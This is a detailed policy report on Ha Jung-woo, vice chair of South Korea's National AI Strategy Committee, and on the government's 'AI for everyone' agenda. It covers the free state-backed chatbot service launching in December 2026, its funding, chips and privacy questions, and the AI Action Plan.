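# Ha Jung-woo and South Korea's "AI for everyone" agenda

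## Who Ha Jung-woo is and what "AI for everyone" means

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist who has held two of the most senior AI posts in President Lee Jae-myung's government. He was the first senior presidential secretary for AI from June 2025 to April 2026. Since 31 August 2026 he has been standing (full-time) vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president uses to coordinate AI policy across ministries. When he took the second post, he committed himself to "AI for everyone" (*modu-ui AI*), the Lee government's aim that all citizens share in the benefits of AI.

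Ha is from Busan and earned his three degrees in computer science at Seoul National University. In 2015 he joined the research arm of Naver, the company behind the country's largest web portal. He led its Clova AI Research group for three years from 2017 and its AI Lab from October 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*. By 2025 he was head of the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud and had helped build HyperCLOVA X, Naver's large Korean-language model. He was also active in policy circles, sometimes attending more than 40 events a month.

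Lee appointed Ha to the new post on 15 June 2025, twelve days after winning the presidency. According to The Korea Times (2025), Ha was to oversee AI investment and infrastructure and report to the chief of staff for policy. He held the post for ten months. Leaders of the ruling Democratic Party wanted a well-known technocrat to run against Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister, in a parliamentary by-election in Busan, and repeatedly asked Ha. Lee approved his resignation on 28 April 2026. People in the industry told Digital Today that they regretted his leaving with the government's main AI projects unfinished, and one cloud executive found the decision "extremely bewildering". Others speculated that he wanted to push the necessary laws through the National Assembly or had found the limits of what a presidential aide can do.

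Ha lost narrowly to Han on 3 June, with 41.26% of the vote to Han's 42.96%, a gap of 1,382 ballots, according to The Korea Times' *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory* (2026). On 30 August the presidential office named Ha vice chair of the committee, a seat vacant since his predecessor, Lim Moon-young, left in May to run in a by-election himself.

### Two posts, and who else decides

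At his first press conference as vice chair, Ha distinguished his new job from his old one (최 and 안 (2026), in *[일문일답] 하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토*). He said the AI secretary's office is a staff organisation that plans items of national importance, then coordinates and supports the ministries that carry them out. He called the committee, where ministers sit with private experts, an executing organisation, and he wants it to lead large projects that no single ministry could manage.

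The committee has limited power to execute policy by itself. When a reporter asked how it could make ministries act, Ha named two means. The government's evaluation of its ministries now includes their results on AI. The committee can also review AI spending and give an opinion on it, though the Ministry of Planning and Budget still draws up the budget. Both means put pressure on ministries, but the committee doesn't control the money or staff. How much pressure Ha can apply probably depends on the president, who chairs the committee.

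Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, holds much of the direct power. He used to run LG's AI research institute. His ministry buys the GPUs (the chips that most large AI models run on) and oversees the national AI computing centre. It also manages the independent foundation model project, a competition in which selected Korean teams get state support to build their own large, general-purpose models. Bae is also a vice chair of the committee and ran it while Ha's seat was empty, as Ha acknowledged to 최 and 안 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져*.

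The third figure is Lee Hae-min, Ha's successor as presidential secretary, who worked for years at Google and then sat in the National Assembly for a smaller party. The secretary's brief extends to biotechnology, climate technology and energy. The post has also included a coordinating role. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the Korea AI Action Plan, describes the AI secretary as chair of a council of chief AI officers, who are vice-ministers from across the government.

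On the day of the appointments, 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, gave a different version of the division of labour from Ha's, assigning coordination to the presidential office, long-term strategy to the committee and execution to the science ministry. Industry observers in the same article worried that unclear boundaries would leave several bodies reviewing the same project and add steps to each decision. Ha can set the direction of "AI for everyone", chase progress and grade the work, but departments run by other people have to deliver most of what he promises.

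### From campaign pledge to San Francisco

The slogan "AI for everyone" came from Lee Jae-myung's presidential campaign. Yoo (2025) reported in *Support for AI to rise significantly, South Korea's leading presidential candidate says* that Lee made AI the subject of his first election pledge on 14 April 2025. He promised 100 trillion won of investment and at least 50,000 GPUs. According to Bizhankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*, he also used the slogan for a promise of a free Korean equivalent of ChatGPT for the public and support for anyone using AI in education, administration or industry. The label therefore covered both a product and a social aim from the beginning. Lee placed both within a larger idea, the "AI basic society".

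Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker of the conservative People Power Party, ridiculed the package the same day. "When ignorant, all they shout is public, free, and unconditional investment," he wrote, as translated in Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo*. In May, Asia Business Daily's *[Policy Analysis] 'AI Pledges' Presented as a National Solution... Missing the 'How'* reported that experts criticized all the main candidates for offering plenty of vision but little explanation of how to achieve it. That was the better criticism, because in July, with Lee in office, Heo Eun-ah of the National Planning Committee, which did the work of a transition team, was still promising a detailed plan. Heo did explain to Financial News' *[Interview] Heo Eun-ah, National Planning Committee Member* (2025) how the free service connected with "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country builds and controls itself.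 The government would take a lead in developing such models and release them as open source, so that every citizen could use them.

When the National AI Strategy Committee began work on 8 September 2025, it listed the AI basic society among twelve strategic areas, alongside computing infrastructure, talent and defence. The president gave the fullest statement of the idea for a foreign audience on 24 July 2026, in a speech to business leaders in California. Lee (2026), in *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, announced an "AI for All" project that would start towards the end of the year and involve all 50 million citizens. It would bring AI into daily life and into public services such as administration, welfare and education. In that passage he justified the project on commercial grounds, saying it would create "the world's most dynamic AI market" and so drive demand for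 the whole industry.

Later in the speech, Lee addressed fairness by describing an "AI Universal Basic Society", in which every citizen's basic rights, from education to healthcare, would be more secure, and small firms, shopkeepers and vulnerable people would not fall behind. He added that Korea was still deliberating on "a new model of distribution" and that no country had a complete answer. So by the summer of 2026 the government had set a launch season for its product, but it had not decided how to put its principle of sharing the gains into practice.

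In this report, "AI for everyone" in lower case means the broad agenda, and "AI for Everyone" with capitals means the service, a set of state-supported chatbots and agents that the government plans to launch before the end of 2026. Agents are systems that carry out tasks such as bookings and applications as well as answering questions. The service could reach every household while most of the money from AI still went to a handful of companies, and the agenda could advance through schools, clinics and small factories whose workers never open the free chatbot.

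Members of the government also want different things from the service. On 8 September, Ha described it as the first step towards an AI industry that can survive without state help (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*). In his account, use generates data that improve the models, better models attract more users, and the government can "fade out" once people value the service enough to pay for it. The president has put more weight on entitlement. In a cabinet exchange, he wanted a free minimum for every citizen, with charges only for upgrades (김, *Can free AI for everyone be sustained?*). The two positions are compatible if revenue from paying customers can cover the cost of the free tier. If it cannot, someone will have to choose between a self-supporting industry and a state-funded entitlement.

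### The inaugural statement and the earlier proposals

Ha set out three priorities when he took office on 31 August, according to the English account in Financial News' *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues* (2026). The first is to pool national resources so that South Korea becomes one of the world's top three AI powers. The second is an AI transformation of industry, the public sector and daily life. "AI transformation" is the Korean policy term for rebuilding work around AI. The third is AI for everyone. Ha said AI must expand opportunity for all citizens and improve their quality of life, with the benefits spread evenly across companies, regions, generations and social classes.

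Most of the concrete content was under the first two headings. Ha tied them to three "mega projects", in semiconductors, data centres and physical AI (robots and other machines that AI controls), and presented these as a way for the regions to grow along with the capital. The third priority is more of a standard for judging the other two. It holds that AI should not be a technology for only a few companies or one class, and that its economic gains should be shared. *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집* (안, 2026) quotes Ha as saying, in Korean, that the fruits of AI-driven growth must not be concentrated in a few firms or particular classes. A free chatbot addresses access fairly directly, but showing that the gains are shared would require evidence about profits, wages and jobs, which chatbot sign-ups cannot provide.

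Before he entered government, Ha's best-known proposals were for the state to secure AI chips and provide them to Korean firms, which would in turn release their language models as open source. People already worried that a few companies would end up with the chips. According to Bizhankook, Ha answered that the state could guarantee fair distribution if the chips were public assets. His argument was mainly about sharing among developers. The emphasis on generations and classes in 2026 is closer to the president's platform than to Ha's earlier campaigning.

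*AI War 2.0*, which Ha wrote with Han Sang-gi of the consultancy TechFrontier while still at Naver Cloud, came out shortly after his appointment. In it they called for a dedicated ministry of AI and digital innovation, Korea Economic Daily reported in *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book*. In their view, the central problem was that nobody had authority over the whole process from planning through budget to execution. Ha argued that promoting the science ministry to deputy-prime-minister level would mean nothing without real powers, and that presidential secretaries "are only assistants". The two also proposed 500,000 advanced AI chips by 2030 (ten times the number in Lee's pledge), a national institute for superintelligence research, and a defence AI fund worth a fifth of the military research budget.

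The government raised the science ministry to deputy-prime-minister rank, a step Ha had dismissed, and gave the coordinating job to a committee instead of creating the ministry he had described. Ha now calls that committee the country's top "control tower" for AI. It can comment on a budget but does not hold one, a power his own book treats as essential. His current post is still stronger in some respects than his previous one, which he considered too weak.

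### How people received the appointment

The first reaction in June 2025 was warm. Industry figures told Asia Business Daily that Ha knew from experience where government policy got stuck, and they saw his selection as a sign that practitioners would now shape policy. Asia Business Daily's profile of Ha and Bae, *Ha Jungwoo from Naver and Bae Kyunghoon from LG Take the Lead*, also mentioned doubts about whether the two could command large organisations and a fear that too much attention to sovereign AI would crowd out other work.

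Naver's shares rose by as much as 58% in the weeks after Lee took office, according to Bizhankook's *Naver and Kakao "Smile" at Government AI Policy*. Shares in its rival Kakao nearly doubled between 20 May and 24 June, which suggests that investors were betting on the government's AI plans in general more than on Ha's former employer. Smaller travel, used-car and shopping platforms feared that if state support went mainly to the largest firms, they would lose market share or come to depend on those firms' models. Naver was one of the firms people had in mind in 2025, and Ha himself voiced the same worry about "a few companies" a year later.

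The political objection grew with each further appointment. On 23 June 2025 Lee nominated Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, as minister for small businesses and startups. In Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jaemyung Administration Ushers in 'Naver Era' with Consecutive Appointments*, a presidential official replied to critics that the country had to drop the idea that particular companies were getting favours if it wanted to break down the walls between the public and private sectors. The official offered no safeguard in that reply, such as a rule on when an official must step aside. In July a third Naver alumnus was up for a cabinet post, and Ahn Cheol-soo posted a message titled "Naver Again?", according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo Criticizes Appointment of Hwiyoung Choi*. His party's media committee raised a separate issue, the political neutrality of a company that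 distributes much of the nation's news.

By June 2026, when President Lee nominated Han Seong-sook as prime minister, the press was calling the group the "Naver line". Lee and Yoon (2026), in *The 'Naver Group' Emerges as the Core of the National AI Strategy*, set out the case for the group, which is that spreading AI to schools, offices and small shops takes people who have run large-scale services, and that earlier governments used internet executives mostly for publicity. Ahn Jeong-sang of Chung-Ang University answered that balanced policy requires consulting a wider range of experts.

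Ha's earlier comments are a more specific reason for concern. While at Naver, he told MLex that the company was promoting sovereign AI as a business model (*South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*, 2024). A year later, sovereign AI was national policy and he was helping to direct it. This does not make the policy wrong, and the president and Bae held the same view, though Bae also came from a company that builds Korean models. But the government took much of its advice on whether to support domestic models from people who had made their careers building them.

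The sharpest allegation concerns Upstage, an AI startup in which Ha held shares when he became secretary. In August 2025 the government chose Upstage and Naver Cloud as two of the five participants in the independent foundation model project, and Upstage later received 560 billion won from a government-backed fund. Han Dong-hoon called this a serious conflict of interest during the by-election campaign, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*.

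Upstage responded, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage*, that Ha had received 10,000 shares for advising it on AI education from 2021, with Naver's approval. When he entered office, he put 5,556 of them into a blind trust, as the ethics law provides. He returned the other 4,444, which he had not yet fully earned, to the chief executive at their face value of 100 won each under the shareholder agreement. Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Han, found the price suspicious because the shares reportedly traded for tens of thousands of won, and suggested that Ha might reclaim them after leaving office. Upstage said the contract reserved returned shares for recruiting and paying staff. Ha's campaign called the claims groundless and threatened legal action.

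Han's case, as reported, is based on timing and ownership, and it does not show that Ha influenced the selection. The company's account explains where the shares went but does not establish whether Ha kept out of decisions about Upstage while he was secretary. A blind trust removes an owner's control over shares but not their financial interest in the shares' value.

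## The free AI service for every resident

AI for Everyone consists of three services that the government plans to launch together on 15 December 2026. Three consortia are building them, led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messenger. Each consortium must offer a general chatbot comparable to ChatGPT and a public-service agent, which is meant to find benefits a person qualifies for and apply on their behalf. Naver, Ha's former employer, leads none of the consortia, but Upstage, the startup in which he held shares, supplies models to KT's.

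According to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, the science ministry explained the terms to applicants on 21 July. Companies must provide the essential functions free and without usage limits. They may charge for specialised or advanced features, or fund them with advertising. At least 50% of the AI in each service must come from independently built Korean foundation models, and at least 30% from Korean models that other companies made. Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, give the combined minimum as 80%. Companies may use foreign models only for functions that Korean ones can't easily provide, such as very difficult reasoning.

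The three companies' services differ mostly in how people will reach the AI. The ministry confirmed the service names on 2 December, according to *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026).

| Lead company | Service | Main ways to reach it | Main Korean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Adot All | Phone calls, text messages, app | SK Telecom's A.X K2 |
| Kakao | TokTok Baksa ("Dr TokTok") | KakaoTalk, phone calls through LG Uplus | Kakao's Kanana, LG's K-EXAONE |
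| KT | Ieum Cube | Daum web portal, Genie TV, app, partners' shopping and property sites | Models from Upstage, Motif Technologies and others |

SK Telecom has made the most direct attempt to reach people who avoid apps. They will be able to call a set number or send a text, and the AI will answer. The company also plans to issue 83 kinds of official certificate and have the AI call shops and public offices for the user, according to *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026).

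Much of this will come after the launch. In July the ministry wanted to launch both the chatbot and the public-service agent in December. By late November it planned to open mainly with chatbots and connect specialised agents from 2027, including one that books high-speed train tickets. Some public services should arrive sooner. According to *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* (김, 2026), the government has promised 31 services by the end of 2026 and 15 more in 2027, including tax advice and electronic certificates. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said on 1 December that the service might not be finished until 2027.

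### Five months from call to launch

Bae presented the project on 13 July at a national meeting on fiscal strategy, where he said everyone should learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic (정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*). Applications closed on 11 August. The ministry had expected about ten bidders but got six, and it chose three on 28 August.

The scoring favoured companies that already had large audiences. At the presentation stage, judges gave up to 50 points for accessibility and plans to win users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for contribution to the domestic industry, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*. Those weights suit a policy of reaching everyone, but they also mean that the ministry chose the winners partly for their phone networks and messenger. It must now hope that their AI is good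 enough to keep users.

The ministry wanted a beta version in September. In July it admitted that the schedule was tight, but said it was feasible because companies would build on existing models. *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (유, 2026) reported that testing began on 16 October, at first only with staff of the participating companies and public bodies.

### Money, chips and users

About 23 million people in South Korea, or 44.5% of the population, use generative AI, and nearly 29 million do not. By the ministry's count, about 21 million of the users have free versions of foreign services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and about 2 million pay. The service has the separate tasks of moving people from foreign chatbots and persuading others to try one for the first time.

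Each consortium aims for 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026, company executives said on 4 September (안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토" [일문일답]*). The combined target is 15 million users a little over two weeks after launch. This is less demanding than it looks, because Kakao can show the service to some 49 million KakaoTalk users and KT can place it on websites that people already visit. Someone who opens the service only once in December may also count as a monthly user.

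The government plans to spend 250 billion won on the service in 2027. *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026) lists about 170 billion won to lease some 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, 30 billion won in direct support split equally among the consortia, and 50 billion won to add agents from other developers. These figures are from the government's proposal. The cabinet approved the 2027 budget on 1 September, but the National Assembly has the final decision.

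The plan would cost about 4,900 won for each of the country's 51 million residents. With 15 million users, it would cost about 16,700 won per user a year, or 1,400 won a month. The cost per person would be somewhat higher, since anyone who uses two of the services is counted twice. Dividing by 5 million users gives 50,000 won each, but 5 million is only one consortium's target.

The ministry announced on 28 August that the three consortia would share 512 chips in 2026, with 256 for the top-ranked bidder and 128 for each of the others (안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*). It has not published the ranking. 서 (2026), in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*, wrote in September that each consortium would get 512, but the ministry's total matches the split it offered in July and is the right figure.

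Whether this is enough depends on how people use the service. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) estimates the capacity of 256 chips from Nvidia's benchmark for a mid-sized model, in which one chip produces about 10,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second. If each person asks four questions a day, each answer takes 500 tokens and peak demand is six times the average, 256 chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day. A consortium with 128 chips could serve 9.2 million, well above its target.

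Those assumptions are generous. Some Korean companies are building models with over 500 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the benchmark, and larger models generally need more computing for each answer. Agents also use many more tokens than simple chat because they look things up and work through several steps. If each person used ten times as many tokens, the smaller allocation would serve about 920,000 people a day. The 2026 chips look adequate for a modest chatbot, but the agents will probably depend on the much larger supply planned for 2027.

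### Ha's argument that the service can pay for itself

Ha argued on 8 September that use produces data, the data improve the models, better models draw more users, some users pay, and state support fades out. 안 reported that he wants the resulting system to sustain itself abroad as well as in Korea.

The rules permit the first two steps. An operator may use people's data to improve its service if they consent or if it removes identifying details. It must also store the data and take responsibility for leaks. But sometimes one company collects the conversations and another builds the model. Conversations with KT's users can improve Upstage's models only if Upstage receives the data in a form that is still useful.

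The data is much less certain to close the gap with foreign AI. Foreign companies can learn from their users too, and they already have 21 million in South Korea alone. When use improves a product, the company with the most users normally benefits most. Ha's argument is stronger for data that foreign companies rarely see, such as where people get stuck when they apply for a Korean benefit.

The operators make modest claims about quality. Kim Se-woong, a Kakao vice president, said in September that Korean AI might struggle for now to beat American tools on performance alone, and promised convenience instead. An SK Telecom planner said in October that the company was following global rivals who moved too fast for it, and that it would launch early and improve the service as customers reacted (김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*). Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company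 42Maru, said in August that domestic models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones.

Bae was more confident on 1 December. He said the project had first aimed to match free foreign services and had now reached at least 90% of the performance of paid ones. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test behind it. In July his ministry had said that users' experience would matter more than benchmark scores, and that it might replace an operator that attracted very few people.

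Bae also warned the operators in September that the service would fail if "we fail to create clear differentiation compared to foreign AI services," according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon*. He called it arguably the hardest of the year's AI projects. The main reasons to switch are unlimited free use, for people who reach the daily caps on foreign chatbots, and direct access to public services. That access is harder for a foreign company to copy, but it depends on the agents that mostly arrive in 2027. People who use no AI today may be easier to win, since they have no favourite chatbot to give up and can start with a phone call.

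Getting users to pay is the weakest step. About one in eleven Korean users of generative AI now pays for it. If the same share of 15 million people paid for the new services, each of the 1.3 million customers would have to spend about 16,000 won a month to replace the state's 250 billion won. This rough estimate leaves out advertising revenue and the companies' own costs. That price is conceivable, but the people who pay today are mostly buying higher limits and stronger models from foreign companies. The Korean operators must give away unlimited use, so they will have to sell something else, probably agents.

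How the government distributes support could also make the last step harder. From March 2027, it will probably allocate money for GPUs according to actual use. This gives operators a reason to improve their services, but an operator that starts charging may lose users and, as a result, GPU funding.

Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, described the same exit as Ha did. He wrote in a post on 21 July that the state would carry the early risk and withdraw once the market could sustain itself (최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장*). On the same day he said that AI should be treated as a basic right (Bahk (2026), in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). The government will find it difficult to withdraw funding from something it has called a right.

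### The dispute over free provision

Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper, argued against the funding model. Internet companies turned user data into targeted advertising, he wrote, but conversations with a chatbot don't automatically bring in enough to cover the cost of computing, and agents cost even more. He also expected a conflict over who decides what is free. The public would blame the government if companies limited use to save money, but the government would be interfering in private companies' prices and designs if it demanded more functions.

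Bae had told the president that the service would be free through 2028, after which companies would lead it. Kim feared that keeping it free any longer would make it dependent on subsidies. He suggested helping citizens use AI tools already on the market, with special support for vulnerable groups. That would cost less and let people choose the best product, but most would presumably choose a foreign one, so it would do little for Ha's aim of building a domestic industry.

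President Lee reopened the question of free access at a cabinet meeting on 1 December, two weeks before the launch. When Bae named free access as the service's first advantage, Lee replied that it was "not very desirable". He said people place little value on free things and should pay something, even if they get the money back. He asked for a method that was not free but placed no burden on users, according to *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026). He did not propose to end public support for the service.

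Lee's first reason was the value people place on the service. His second was competition, because companies that receive a fixed subsidy have no reason to work hard. He suggested giving citizens coupons for the AI service they preferred, so that operators would earn more by attracting more people. This resembles the consumer choice Kim wanted, though Lee had the participating Korean companies in mind.

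He also proposed a "data dividend". The more people use Korean AI, the more data they produce and the better it becomes, so he wanted the people who contribute data to share in the benefit. Bae replied that users who agreed to share their activity data might earn mileage points. Lee also suggested giving points to people who study with the service. They could exchange the points for local currency, a kind of voucher accepted by shops in their area.

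None of this has changed the launch terms. On the evening of 1 December, Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) still described a free service, with vouchers and the data dividend under review. The ministry confirmed the date and shared brand the next day, and 김's report of that announcement mentions no fee. Residents should therefore be able to use the basic functions for free from 15 December, while the government considers whether to introduce some form of payment and refund later.

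The data dividend is the closest the service has come to sharing the gains from AI as well as access to it. Even a dividend of 1,000 won a month for 15 million people would cost 180 billion won a year, nearly three-quarters of the planned budget. If the state paid, taxpayers would be paying people for data that improve private companies' products. If the companies paid, they would take longer to become self-sufficient. Payment by volume would also favour heavy users over the older and less confident people the phone service is meant to reach, and some users would generate worthless conversations to collect points.

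### Privacy, agents and evaluation

A dividend would also complicate consent, because people who share their data for money may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. The services could hold very sensitive material. SK Telecom plans to explain users' medical check-ups and prescriptions to them, and KT is developing a consent-based memory of each person's interests, schedule and unfinished tasks.

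An agent can take a wrong action as well as leak data. SK Telecom's agent would call a restaurant from the user's own number, say that it is an AI and make a booking. In October the company was still working on the problems this raises with identity checks, security and payments. Kakao wants outside developers to offer agents in a marketplace, and is preparing a system to vet them so that they don't take personal data without permission or harm users. Starting with chatbots gives the companies more time to solve these problems, and is probably the best safety decision in the plan.

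The government arranged security checks before the beta with the Personal Information Protection Commission, the Korea Internet & Security Agency and the national AI safety institute. By 1 December a red team was attacking the service to find weaknesses, and the ministry was setting up a team to handle public feedback. The ministry's rules make the operators responsible for errors. Kim argued in the column that citizens will hold the government responsible anyway, because it is promoting the product as a national service. This seems likely when an agent gives wrong advice about a state benefit.

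In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, an essay for the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, Haggard (2026) admires the project and expects it to launch on time. But he argues that South Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services. The proposed 2027 budget gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, of which 15.2 billion won, about 0.16%, is for developing AI safety technology. The safety allocation has doubled in a year, and it doesn't include everything companies and other agencies spend on safety.

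South Korea has a comprehensive AI law, in force since January 2026, which requires companies to manage risks in sensitive fields such as healthcare and public services. Haggard argues that somebody must also be able to measure the results. A red team can find a leak or a dangerous answer before launch, but researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with non-users to learn whether the service helps people obtain benefits they had missed or misdirects some of them.

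## AI in government and industry, and the case for Korean models

Most of "AI for everyone" depends on how ministries and firms use AI in their own work. The government's programme for this is the Korea AI Action Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2028. The National AI Strategy Committee drafted the plan in 2025, while Ha was AI secretary, and finalised it on 25 February 2026. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries, with deadlines.

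### How the plan should change ministries and firms

The plan has three policy axes covering twelve areas. The first is about producing AI and covers computing and data infrastructure, next-generation technology, talent, models and regulation. The second is about using AI to transform industry, public services, the regions, culture and defence. The third, the "global AI basic society", covers welfare, work and education at home, and cooperation with other countries.

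According to the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), the science ministry has 121 of the recommendations and the education ministry is next with 32. About four-fifths of them are due by the end of 2026, but many of those deadlines are for documents. For example, the science ministry had until the end of March to write a strategy for physical AI and until the end of June to write one for data centres. A ministry can meet such a deadline before any firm or citizen notices a difference, so the number of completed recommendations is a weak measure of progress.

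As AI secretary, Ha chaired the council of ministries' chief AI officers, which discussed a draft of the plan. His successor, Lee Hae-min, first chaired it on 2 October 2026, at its fifth meeting. She said that walls between ministries slow down good policies (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*).

As vice chair, Ha relies on the two levers he named in August, evaluating ministries and reviewing AI budgets. Evaluation gives ministries a reason to care about AI, but they will work toward whatever the evaluators reward, even if that is only finished plans. Budget review works slowly. The cabinet approved the 2027 budget the day after Ha took office, so the 2028 budget will be the first he can influence from the start.

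### The months without leaders

The secretary's post was empty from 28 April until 1 September 2026, and the vice chair's from May until the end of August. Ha's decision to run for parliament had created one of these vacancies. In the spring, an industry official told Digital Today that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had become extremely important but could not fully replace an AI secretary. Ha partly agreed, saying at his first press conference that tasks needing quick and effective action had not moved forward enough during the "leadership vacancy".

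Projects run by a single ministry continued. Over the summer the science ministry took bids for AI for Everyone, chose the winners, and judged the second round of its foundation model competition. In July the government announced that by the end of the year 47 central agencies would get "On-AI", an AI system for officials' internal work (안 (2026), in *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전…연말까지 47개 중앙기관에 '온-AI' 도입*).

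Work that needed several ministries to agree was more vulnerable to delay. The committee had until the end of June to design a joint system for the government's chief technology, AI and data officers. Other ministries were then to turn the design into an action plan by September and draft laws by December, so a late design would hold up both.

The full committee did not meet between 25 February and 6 November, a gap of more than eight months according to *국가AI전략위, 하정우 체제 첫 전체회의…AI 행동계획 '실행 궤도' 올릴까* (김, 2026). The vacancies account for about half of it, since both posts were filled for the first two months and Ha took another two to call a meeting after he arrived. The criticism is therefore fair on coordination, but the vacancies don't explain the whole delay.

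### What the committee decided on 6 November

Ha chaired the November meeting, which approved three items: a framework for AI legislation, seven task forces and a plan for sharing government data.

박 reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (2026) that the current National Assembly had received 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. Under the AI strategy committee's legislative framework, ministries should first try to amend the AI Basic Act, the general AI law in force since January, or another existing law. Defence and national security are exceptions because the Act does not cover them, and the committee also left room for a separate law on data centres. Ministries should clarify companies' existing duties before adding new ones. They should legislate quickly if misuse of AI threatens people's lives, safety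 or basic rights and current law cannot deal with it.

Three of the task forces report directly to Ha. They deal with young people, superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and international cooperation. The other four cover cyber resilience, culture, training data, and a Korean "full stack" of chips, models and services.

Their targets vary in quality. The full-stack group has targets that anyone can check. According to the committee's announcement, it must verify at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips, build three services and deploy them at five or more sites. The superintelligence group has until June 2027 to identify ten additional tasks for the Action Plan, which is an odd target because the committee has promised to move from plans to results.

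The main weakness members raised was funding. Cho Joon-hee, head of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association, noted that some groups will deliver proposals in March 2027, after the government has fixed that year's budget. Ha answered that the committee would connect the groups to programmes that ministries already fund, and discuss new money in the longer term (김 (2026), in *데이터만 모으면 되나"…국가AI전략위서 AI 정책 실행력 도마에*). That is realistic, but the first year's work will have to fit budgets that ministries drew up for other purposes.

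### Sharing data between public bodies

The data plan is a good test of the public-sector part of the agenda, because an AI agent can't tell people which benefits they qualify for if separate agencies hold the relevant records. When the committee wrote the Action Plan, South Korea had about 200 data platforms, which were poorly standardised and contained some out-of-date content.

The interior ministry's answer is a "government-wide data pipeline". Officials use an AI search tool to find which public body holds the data they need, then use the data or ask that body to share it. When several bodies need the same information, the government plans to clean and combine it into one dataset. It will focus on problems that involve more than one ministry, such as welfare, youth employment, shrinking regions and disasters.

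Part of this exists. The government built the underlying platform in April 2026 and began a pilot of the pipeline in September. Institutions had registered 54,768 shared datasets by October, and the service was open to 848 institutions by November. A related amendment to the AI Basic Act passed in October. According to the science ministry, training data from government projects must now go to AI Hub, a public data library.

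These figures measure supply. They do not show how often officials use the data, how quickly agencies answer requests or whether anyone receives a benefit sooner as a result.

Cho gave the committee an example of the work that remains. To tell someone whether health insurance will pay for another dental scaling, the service needs the date of their last treatment and the insurance rules, and someone has to build software that applies those rules. Bae replied that ministries were running about 30 AI projects with public data and that the government was setting up a development team to connect them to AI for Everyone. He admitted that linking the data was difficult.

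Baek Eun-ok, who leads the committee's data division, questioned the design because copying agencies' data to a central platform means the government pays to maintain it twice, and the copy goes out of date whenever the original changes. She preferred to let authorised users query the original through a secure connection. The interior ministry said it would recommend this for data that change often. Agencies also fear being blamed if something goes wrong after they share data, and health minister Jeong Eun-kyeong asked for clear standards on linking personal information. Without them, officials at the health insurer have good reason to refuse requests, even if the search tool is good.

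In November 2025 the government chose ten "AI public welfare projects", including a tax adviser and a system to block phone scams. It planned to finish the data and models in 2026 and expand the services nationwide from 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Leading the Application of AI Public Services for Citizens*.

### Recording what skilled workers know

One of Ha's priorities in industry is tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have gained from experience but never written down. For instance, a machinist may know from the sound of a tool that it is about to fail. Ha said in August that skilled workers in small and mid-sized regional firms were ageing, and he promised to help those firms preserve and use the workers' knowledge.

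To do this, a firm has to record a worker's decisions and the conditions at the time, such as temperature or vibration. Engineers can then train a model on the records and test whether it makes good decisions in new cases. Several ministries already fund projects to turn tacit knowledge into data, and Ha wants the committee to connect them with one another and with the wider AI transformation of industry.

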